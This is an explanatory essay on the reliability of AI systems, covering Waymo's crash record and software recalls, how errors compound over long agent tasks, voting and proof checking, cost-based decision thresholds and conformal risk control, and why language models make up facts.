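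The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those human rates are more likely too low than too high.

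The comparison does not account for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it reflects present traffic rather than what a careful driver could achieve. Waymo would prefer to add a comparison with unimpaired drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. There is better evidence on whether the taxis are safer only because they are newer vehicles. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than for recent models.

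Outside analysts have raised further objections, which Quartz summarises from the *Los Angeles Times*. The taxis drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, severe crashes are too rare to give large counts, and most of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo's method has passed peer review, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The paper covered 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash in which the taxis did significantly worse than people. Researchers can also check the crash counts against federal reports, although the mileage comes from the company.

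None of these objections seems large enough to overturn a difference of this size on ordinary city streets. But the figures cover only mapped roads and leave out freeways, where several of Waymo's recurring failures took place.

### School buses

A failure that causes no crash does not appear in the crash record. In September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The regulator thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

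In the recall notice it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the fault to an earlier software update. The taxis already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The update, released on 20 August, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The new prediction method sometimes triggered the feature while a taxi was waiting for a school bus, so the software classified the taxi as being in the way and the taxi drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

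Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November they installed a fix on every affected vehicle, so that a taxi no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus. The recall of 3,067 vehicles followed on 10 December. A recall of this kind is a formal declaration of a defect, and the taxis can stay on the road if a software update can correct it. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

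Taxis continued to pass stopped school buses after the fix. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) describes a case from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past the stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

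The January case had a different cause from the September ones, although they look alike from the roadside. The taxi had correctly stopped, and a person gave it the wrong answer. The November fix could have worked as intended without preventing this incident.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo declared the fix complete. The Austin school district alone had documented 19 violations. In one, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

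Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that it could not verify this reply, and that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed. If accurate, the reply suggests that later corrections worked where the first had not. But citations are an incomplete measure, because somebody has to notice the violation and report it, and the first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

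### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo filed four more recalls between May and November 2026. All four concern situations that an experienced driver would recognise but might meet only a few times a year.

| Failure | Recall filed | Vehicles | Remedy when filed or last amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update |
| Driving into flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | No driving where or when floods are likely |
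| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update and better information about closures |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving |
| Misjudging manual traffic control | November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update |

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty taxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day so that taxis would avoid fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo was still developing a lasting repair when it filed the notice in May.

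This remedy narrowed the operating limits, the conditions in which a system may run, without changing how the taxis drive. It works like abstention for a whole fleet. The failure rate falls at once because the taxis stay away from flooded roads, but the fault remains and could reappear if water collects somewhere the maps and weather rules do not cover.

Freeways show what can happen when a company widens the limits again. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, as Fox News reports. The next spring, taxis began to enter construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries:

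- One taxi on 11 April and five on 19 April passed signs for closed ramps in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the taxis' information about closures.
- Seven taxis on 18 May drove between the cones that marked a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

In the May cases, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated it to recognise such zones better, give them higher priority and slow down inside them. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June.

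The taxis began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Around the same time, a taxi tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were weaving across the lanes to slow traffic, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the taxis from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the taxis had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo answered that the latest entries had involved no collisions or injuries, and it also stopped freeway trips in its other markets. It was still working on a software remedy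 when it filed the closed-lane recall later that month.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that before the hand-signal recall, a taxi followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something then blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

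### A long tail or failed repairs

Little in this record suggests that irreducible error caused the failures. The taxi in the flood detected the water, and the taxi in Austin stopped for the bus before it asked for help. After the officer disappeared from view, a system that remembered the earlier hand signals could still have used them. People usually handle such scenes with less information than a taxi's sensors collect, so a better system should be able to handle them too.

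A floor is more plausible for crashes, because Waymo controls only one of the vehicles. Its taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark at intersections (15 against 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 against 169). Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the taxis' injury crashes. They include cases in which another driver hits the taxi from behind. Better software might prevent some of these, for instance by braking earlier and more gently, but a taxi waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit.

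The failures fit the long-tail view well, because floods, closed ramps, traffic breaks and hidden police officers have little in common except that each is rare. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan expects many more such failures, because driving is partly a social activity. For example, a person directing traffic may not be a police officer, or may wave a taxi towards a road it isn't allowed to use. Hogan thinks Waymo will have to solve these cases "recall by recall" as it meets them.

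But the simplest long-tail model assumes that a repaired failure stays repaired, and two of these failures recurred. Taxis passed school buses after the November 2025 fix and entered closed lanes after the June 2026 fix. The school-bus fault also began with an update meant to improve the software, as one would expect if corrections create new errors. Opening freeways to riders also fits this view, because it exposed the taxis to situations they had rarely met on city streets.

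How one sorts the failures affects which explanation looks better, though not the danger to the people working behind the cones. If "entering a closed freeway lane" is one failure type, the June repair failed. If passing a ramp sign, driving between cones and entering the lanes closed in the autumn are three types, the June repair may have worked on the first two, and the third is another rare failure from the tail. Waymo could test this by replaying the April and May scenes in its simulator with the autumn software. If the taxis stay out of the closed lanes in the replay, the autumn failures are new types, and if they still drive in, the repair failed.

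The crash data give less support to the idea that new places bring new faults. Expanding to a new city apparently caused less trouble than expanding to a new kind of road. Waymo's June comparison includes Atlanta, a recent addition, where the taxis drove 8.6 million miles without a crash that caused serious injury. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes, so this is weak evidence by itself. But the taxis also had 87% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have, which is statistically firmer evidence. Waymo quotes Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher, who considers the consistency across locations a reason to trust the conclusions.

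### Why counting incidents is not enough

A growing fleet can have more incidents even as its software becomes safer. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week in October 2025 and more than 4 million by June 2026. If the failure rate per mile had halved, the number of failures per week would have stayed roughly the same.

The same problem affects NHTSA's statement that most school-bus incidents came after the fix. The faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, about nine weeks before the fix was complete. At 2 million miles a week, the taxis drove about 18 million miles in those nine weeks. In the 50 weeks from the fix to the query, they drove perhaps 175 million miles, assuming an average of 3.5 million a week. School holidays reduce the difference, so the later period might have contained seven times as much driving near school buses.

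If 60% of the incidents came after the fix, the rate per mile fell by almost four fifths, but if 90% did, it rose by more than a quarter. Both shares are majorities, and NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the real one. People also watched for such incidents more closely after the first investigation made the news, which would raise the later count.

The freeway entries are also hard to count because most of the 13 spring entries came in groups, with five taxis on one day and seven on another. Taxis of the same generation run much the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse the next to arrive. Human drivers make mistakes more independently. The spring entries could be counted as 13 failures, or as three if each group counts as one. Exposure models and Poisson intervals assume independent events, so a group of seven gives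 much less information about the failure rate than seven separate cases would.

Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to news reports, compared with 4,488 in the November 2026 recalls. If each car drives as much as it does now, the failure rate per mile will have to fall by 78% to keep the number of incidents constant. To show whether repairs are working, Waymo would need to publish incidents per school-bus encounter and per freeway mile, with the software version and cause of each incident.

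### A good average and a ban

Waymo and its regulators have looked at different measures. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer said that its taxis had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The officer added that high standards meant recognising when the taxis should behave better. The Austin school district had asked the company to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure that the taxis would obey the law.

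The average crash rate cannot settle this disagreement because it does not measure what worried the school district. A taxi that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds miles but no crash, so it slightly lowers the rate. Serious-injury crashes happen only once per 90 million miles, so they could take many months to reveal a fault like this one, which illegal passes revealed within weeks. Illegal passes are a useful warning if enough of them would eventually lead to a child being hit, but nobody has measured how often that would happen.

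There are also reasons to treat a known fault differently from a general crash rate. A developer can repair a known fault, so a low crash rate elsewhere is a poor reason to leave it in place. The danger falls on particular people, such as schoolchildren and road workers, who gain little from safer driving at distant intersections. Waymo seems to accept some of this reasoning. Its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided on the December recall, so it did not treat ordinary human behaviour as a sufficient excuse.

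In January 2026 a driverless taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi drove cautiously enough for a school zone at drop-off time. Driving with too little caution there could be a fault even if human drivers hit more children per mile.

The defence of Waymo is stronger where a restriction sends passengers back to human drivers. On city streets, where the taxis have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a broad ban would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. The freeway ban is harder to judge because Waymo had too few freeway miles to publish a comparison with human drivers, so its 95% figure does not apply there. Some riders will now take a taxi along slower streets, and others will drive themselves on the freeway. Without a freeway crash rate for the taxis, nobody can calculate whether the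 ban reduces injuries overall.

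## Whether small errors add up over long tasks

A driverless taxi makes thousands of small decisions on every ride, and a language model writing a program chooses thousands of tokens. If part of the error in each step is irreducible, whether the whole task fails depends on what happens after a mistake.

### The compounding argument

The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of the pessimistic answer. Suppose a system makes a mistake at each step with probability e, and a single mistake spoils the task. The probability of getting through n steps is then

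success = (1 − e)^n

With a 1% chance of error at each step, a system completes 10 steps 90% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun applies this reasoning to language models because they write one token at a time, each based on the earlier ones.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds of a mistake at the next. It also assumes that nobody notices or undoes a mistake.

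Even if both assumptions hold, a small improvement in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks. The chance of success falls to 50% after about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at a 1% error and 693 steps at 0.1%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests made of short tasks can therefore give a false impression of slowing progress. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on such a test, but it allows tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. But if the error per step could never fall below 0.1%, an agent that never corrected itself would fail most tasks of more than 700 steps.

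### A half-life for AI agents

METR's tests of AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task on their own, can be used to check the formula. METR describes each agent by its time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the agent.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human explained the results for METR's original 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. It gives each agent a half-life, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the horizon for 50%, and the horizon for 99% about a seventieth.

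People did better on long tasks than this rule predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would complete about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. One possible reason is that people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted the same kind of data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve:

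success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to withdraw the constant rate. For agents and people with the same 50% horizon, the curves give these success rates:

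| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, compounding a constant rate overestimates failures on long tasks and underestimates them on short ones. But the measured rate can also fall because the data mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, with a half-life of one hour for the hard half of the tasks and ten hours for the easy half. In the first hour, 28% of attempts fail. Between the tenth hour and the eleventh, only 7% of the surviving attempts fail, because nearly all the attempts still running are at easy tasks.

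*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this is a general problem. When curves are as shallow as those of most recent models, a failure rate that stays constant, falls or rises within each task can produce exactly the same curve, so METR can't tell which is happening by adding more tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) observed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that all of an agent's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks that the agent nearly always completes and tasks that it nearly always fails. The failures seem to come more from missing skills than from an accumulation of random slips.

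Zhao used the repeated attempts to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task, and found no clear evidence that it falls for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested that the rate rises, which would happen if mistakes lead to more mistakes. But the estimates would also look like this if difficulty grew faster than the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian give some reason to suspect such distortions, since they find that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Separating the two explanations would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

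### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR's 50% horizons have grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

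Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though both doubled at about the same pace. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%, a factor of 14. A constant failure rate would give a factor of three, and Hamilton's typical curve would give a factor between six and seven.

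Part of this gap probably comes from the way METR fits its curve. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes were that large for Opus 4.6, the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons would fall from 14 to about 4.5. The estimates are also noisy. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

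METR does not report a horizon for 99% success. It explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extrapolating from the 50% horizon is unreliable because the result depends heavily on how the failure rate is assumed to change over a task. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of 23 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 implies less than a minute and a half. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work needs that level of reliability.

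### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Errors are not independent if a model's own mistakes affect what it does next. Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, and asking them only to carry out the steps. The models were more likely to err when their input contained their earlier errors. This tendency was weaker in models that reasoned before answering, but not in larger models.

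This effect, called self-conditioning, gives systems that can recover more mistakes to repair. If the error rate per step is 1% until the first mistake and 5% afterwards, the expected number of mistakes over 100 steps is about 2.5, compared with 1 if the rate stayed at 1%. The effect doesn't change LeCun's formula, in which the first mistake already ends the task.

Language models have a similar problem when they generate text. They train on text written by people, but in use they have to continue their own text, including any odd word they have just produced. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman et al., 2019) reports that the entropy of generated text (the model's average uncertainty about its next token) keeps rising as the text gets longer, whereas the loss per token on human writing stays roughly level.

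In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether larger models avoid this drift. They had models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. According to their fitted trends, a model ten times as large drifts about 11% less on the articles and stories, and about 50% less on code.

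Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of rare tokens. A language model has to give some probability to tokens that appeared only once in its training data. If it produces one, it has only one training example of what should follow, and the text that follows goes wrong. The probability of producing such a token is the Good–Turing estimate from the discussion of rare failures, which is the share of items seen exactly once. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to i^(−α), that share falls with the number m of training tokens as m^(1/α − 1). For prose, α is close to 1, so the share hardly falls. For code, α is about 1.5, so the share falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of m.

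Developers can stop the drift by blocking unlikely tokens or by training the model to follow instructions. This training lowers the model's entropy so much that the largest models now have too little. Both methods reduce variety and make the model worse at predicting human text. Cao and colleagues prove that removing the drift without these side effects is possible in principle, but their method is impractical. The drift is a real case of errors compounding, but developers can already suppress it for many purposes.

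### Splitting the task and voting

Several attempts at one step can be more reliable than a single attempt. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, and three attempts are independent. A majority vote is wrong if exactly two attempts are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, or if all three are, which has a probability of 0.1%. The error falls from 10% to 2.8%. More votes reduce it further:

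| Votes per step | Error per step | Success over 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 42% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 91% |

The computation needed grows in proportion to the number of votes, while the error rate falls roughly exponentially. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applied voting to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Without voting, a system would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million per move to have even odds of finishing.

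Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to fresh copies of the model that received only what they needed for that move, so earlier mistakes could not mislead them. The copies voted until one answer led by three votes, and the system made every move correctly. If each vote has a 1% chance of being wrong and there is only one possible wrong answer, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a million moves with a required lead of three, and about once in 96 million with a lead of four. LeCun's formula still applied, but to the error rate left after voting.

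Voting fails when the attempts share a mistake. If every attempt gives the same wrong answer on 2% of steps, more votes can't bring the error rate per step below 2%, and the chance of completing 100 steps can't exceed about 13%. Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of this when a few moves took far more votes than the rest. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were suspiciously long or badly formatted. METR's repeated attempts suggest that shared failures are common on harder tasks. If the input lacks a necessary fact, that also puts the same limit on every attempt's reliability.

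The Tower of Hanoi suits voting unusually well. People know the procedure for solving it, so the task splits into identical small steps, and each step has one right answer that the votes can agree on. Code is harder to vote on, because two correct programs can differ in every line and a vote on their text would count them as different answers. Somebody also has to plan how to split the task, and if that plan is wrong, carrying out every step correctly doesn't help.

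### Proof checkers

A checker that can recognise a correct step removes the need for agreement. If the checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, a model can retry each step until it passes. This takes 1.1 attempts per step on average with a 10% error rate, and ten with a 90% error rate. A higher error rate then makes the task take longer but leaves no mistakes in the result.

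Mathematics comes close to this ideal. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, every line must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks that it does. Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses the theorem the author had in mind, so a person still has to compare the two. But reading a statement is usually far less work than following a long proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45% came with checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *… and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which leaves roughly 400 without. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which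 the other two depended. OpenAI also corrected 14 manuscripts within 24 hours, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026).

Lean can't have verified the withdrawn arguments in full, because it would have rejected an invalid step. Either the three papers had no proof code, or their code left out the faulty part or proved something else. This is an inference from how Lean works, not from any statement by OpenAI. The case also shows errors compounding on a small scale, since one unchecked mistake led to the withdrawal of three papers.

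Most checkers are less reliable than Lean. If a checker misses 1% of wrong answers and the system retries each answer the checker rejects, a 10% error rate per step falls to about 0.11%. The system then completes 100 steps 89% of the time, compared with 0.003% without a checker. This holds only if the misses are scattered randomly among the model's mistakes. If the checker overlooks the same kind of mistake that the model tends to make, retrying will eventually produce a wrong answer that passes. Software tests have this weakness. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole and not only by automatic scoring. Human checkers also make mistakes, as when a remote worker's wrong answer sent a Waymo taxi past a stopped school bus.

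### When checking is cheap enough

Checking also has to happen early enough. Take a task of 1,000 steps with a 1% error per step. If the only check comes at the end and a failure means starting again, the system will need about 23,000 complete attempts, or 23 million steps. If a failure means repeating only the steps since the last check, the system needs about 2,700 steps with a check after every 100, and about 1,010 with a check after every step. Checking every 100 steps therefore removes nearly all of the repeated work, and it can be worthwhile even if each check takes as much work as dozens of steps.

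This is why agents do well on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check intermediate results in seconds, and less well where checking requires an expert's judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

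*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. The forecasts imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September 2026. Naam puts the internal figures at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter.

Much of that discrepancy comes from the forecast, since METR measured no more than 27 hours at 50% success two months later. Dividing 27 hours by the factors of 4.5 and 14 for Opus 4.6 gives an 80% horizon of roughly two to six hours, which is still 10 to 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some of the remaining gap may come from impossible requests, since even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon if a fifth of all requests were impossible as stated.

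An error floor in each step therefore creates one for the whole task only when the checks miss the same errors the model makes, or take so many resources that people skip them. If a step repeatedly fails its check, the system can abstain and hand it to a person, which keeps the mistake out of the result but leaves that part of the work undone.

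## Weighing an error against the cost of avoiding it

Handing a doubtful step to a person takes time and money, and so does further correction. On one view, an error is acceptable if removing it would take more time and money than preventing its harm is worth. It then matters little whether the error is irreducible, because a developer may sensibly leave a reducible error alone, and an irreducible one may be so harmful that nobody should use the system for that task.

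### How much correction is worth paying for

The earlier bound for a driverless car with 1,000 failure types can be turned into a budget. After t test miles, the car fails at most 368/t times per mile. Suppose a test mile costs c, each failure in service does harm worth H, and the fleet will drive M miles in service. If the car fails as often as the bound allows, then

total cost = c·t + 368·H·M/t

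More testing adds to the cost of testing and reduces the expected cost of failures. The total is lowest where the two costs are equal, at t = √(368·H·M/c) test miles. With invented values of $1 per test mile (c), $10,000 per failure (H) and a billion miles in service (M), the developer should test for about 61 million miles. The fleet would then fail about once per 165,000 miles, or about 6,000 times in all, and preventing more of those failures would cost more than it saved.

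If one fleet drives 100 times as many miles as another, its developer should test it over ten times the distance, which cuts the failure rate to a tenth. The tolerable failure rate therefore depends on how widely people use a system as well as on the harm from each failure.

### When to act on a prediction

Costs also determine how sure a system should be before it acts, for instance by blocking an email or referring a patient for a biopsy. Let p be the probability that the email is spam, or that the patient has cancer. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·C_false alarm. Not acting has an expected cost of p·C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

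p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

Suppose losing a genuine email is ten times as bad as letting a spam message through. A spam filter should then block a message only if the probability of spam is above 10/11, or about 91%. If missing a cancer is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a cancer screen should refer everyone whose probability of cancer is above 1%.

A model can be good enough to filter spam but not to screen for cancer, even if its error rates are the same in both uses. Suppose 200 of 1,000 emails are spam, and 200 of 1,000 patients at a clinic for high-risk patients have cancer. In each case, a model that misses 10% of the 200 and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest makes 20 misses and 8 false alarms. Costs in the table are in units of one missed spam message for the filter and one unnecessary biopsy for the clinic.

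| Use | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Cost without the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam filter | 20 | 80 | 100 | 200 (deliver everything) |
| Cancer screen | 1,980 | 8 | 1,988 | 800 (biopsy everyone) |

The filter halves the cost of spam, but the clinic would do better to biopsy everyone than to rely on the model at its current threshold. It could instead lower the threshold. If that left one missed cancer and 320 unnecessary biopsies, the cost would fall to 419, although the error rate would rise from 2.8% to 32%.

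### Handing a case over

A system that can also decline to answer needs another threshold. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for such a system, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based approach. Let an error cost 1 and handing a case to a person cost d. The expected cost of answering is then the chance of error, so the system should hand the case over when that chance exceeds d. On a yes-or-no question, choosing the likelier answer keeps the chance of error at or below 50%, so if d is 0.5 or more, the system should always answer.

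In selective prediction, a system answers some cases itself and hands over the rest, accepting lower coverage (the share it answers) in exchange for fewer errors. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, the model has a 1% chance of error on each of 600, 5% on each of 200, 15% on each of 100 and 40% on each of the last 100. If handing over a case is a tenth as bad as an error, the thresholds compare as follows.

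| Hand over if the chance of error exceeds | Coverage | Errors | Error rate on answered cases | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never hand over | 100% | 71 | 7.1% | 71 |
| 20% | 90% | 31 | 3.4% | 41 |
| 10% | 80% | 16 | 2.0% | 36 |
| 4% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 46 |

The cost is lowest at a threshold of 10%, as the rule predicts. Lowering the threshold to 4% would prevent ten more errors but send 200 more cases to people.

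Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases handed over at each threshold. If lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% makes the system hand over 100 more cases, each of those cases had a 10% to 20% chance of error, so together they should account for 10 to 20 errors. A developer can calculate this without knowing the right answers, but only if the model's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

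### A guarantee for the average case

Conformal risk control sets a threshold without trusting the model's probabilities. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a limit α on the average loss, which can be any measure of error that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The developer then takes three steps:

1. Collect n labelled cases that the model has not trained on, called calibration cases.
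2. Calculate the average loss on them at each level of caution.
3. Choose the least cautious level at which (n × average loss + B)/(n + 1) is no more than α, where B is the largest possible loss.

Adding B amounts to assuming the worst possible loss on the next case. With this margin, the expected loss on a new case is at most α however poor the model is, although a poorer model needs more cautious outputs to meet that limit.

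Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed, and the limit was 10%. With 1,000 calibration images, their average loss could be at most 9.91%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average in the remaining 781 images. The standard deviation was 1.14 points, so many individual splits went over 10%, which the guarantee allows because it covers only the average over splits.

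The limit also applies to the average over patients, which can hide serious failures. A model that misses 2% of the polyp in nine patients and 82% in the tenth meets a 10% limit. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to limit the average loss among the worst cases, which would rule out such a model if the developer set that limit low enough.

Both versions require the new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that the new case could equally well have been any of them. A hospital with a different camera or older patients breaks this condition. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that developers can correct for a known change in the mix of cases by reweighting the calibration data. For other changes, the guarantee weakens as the new cases become less like the old ones. It therefore offers little protection against types of failure that never appeared during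 calibration, such as a driverless taxi's failures on a new kind of road.

### Why language models make up facts

Invented facts, often called hallucinations, are errors that a language model could avoid by declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

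Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that pretraining can produce such errors even if every training document is true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. It assumes that the model is calibrated, which here means that statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text.

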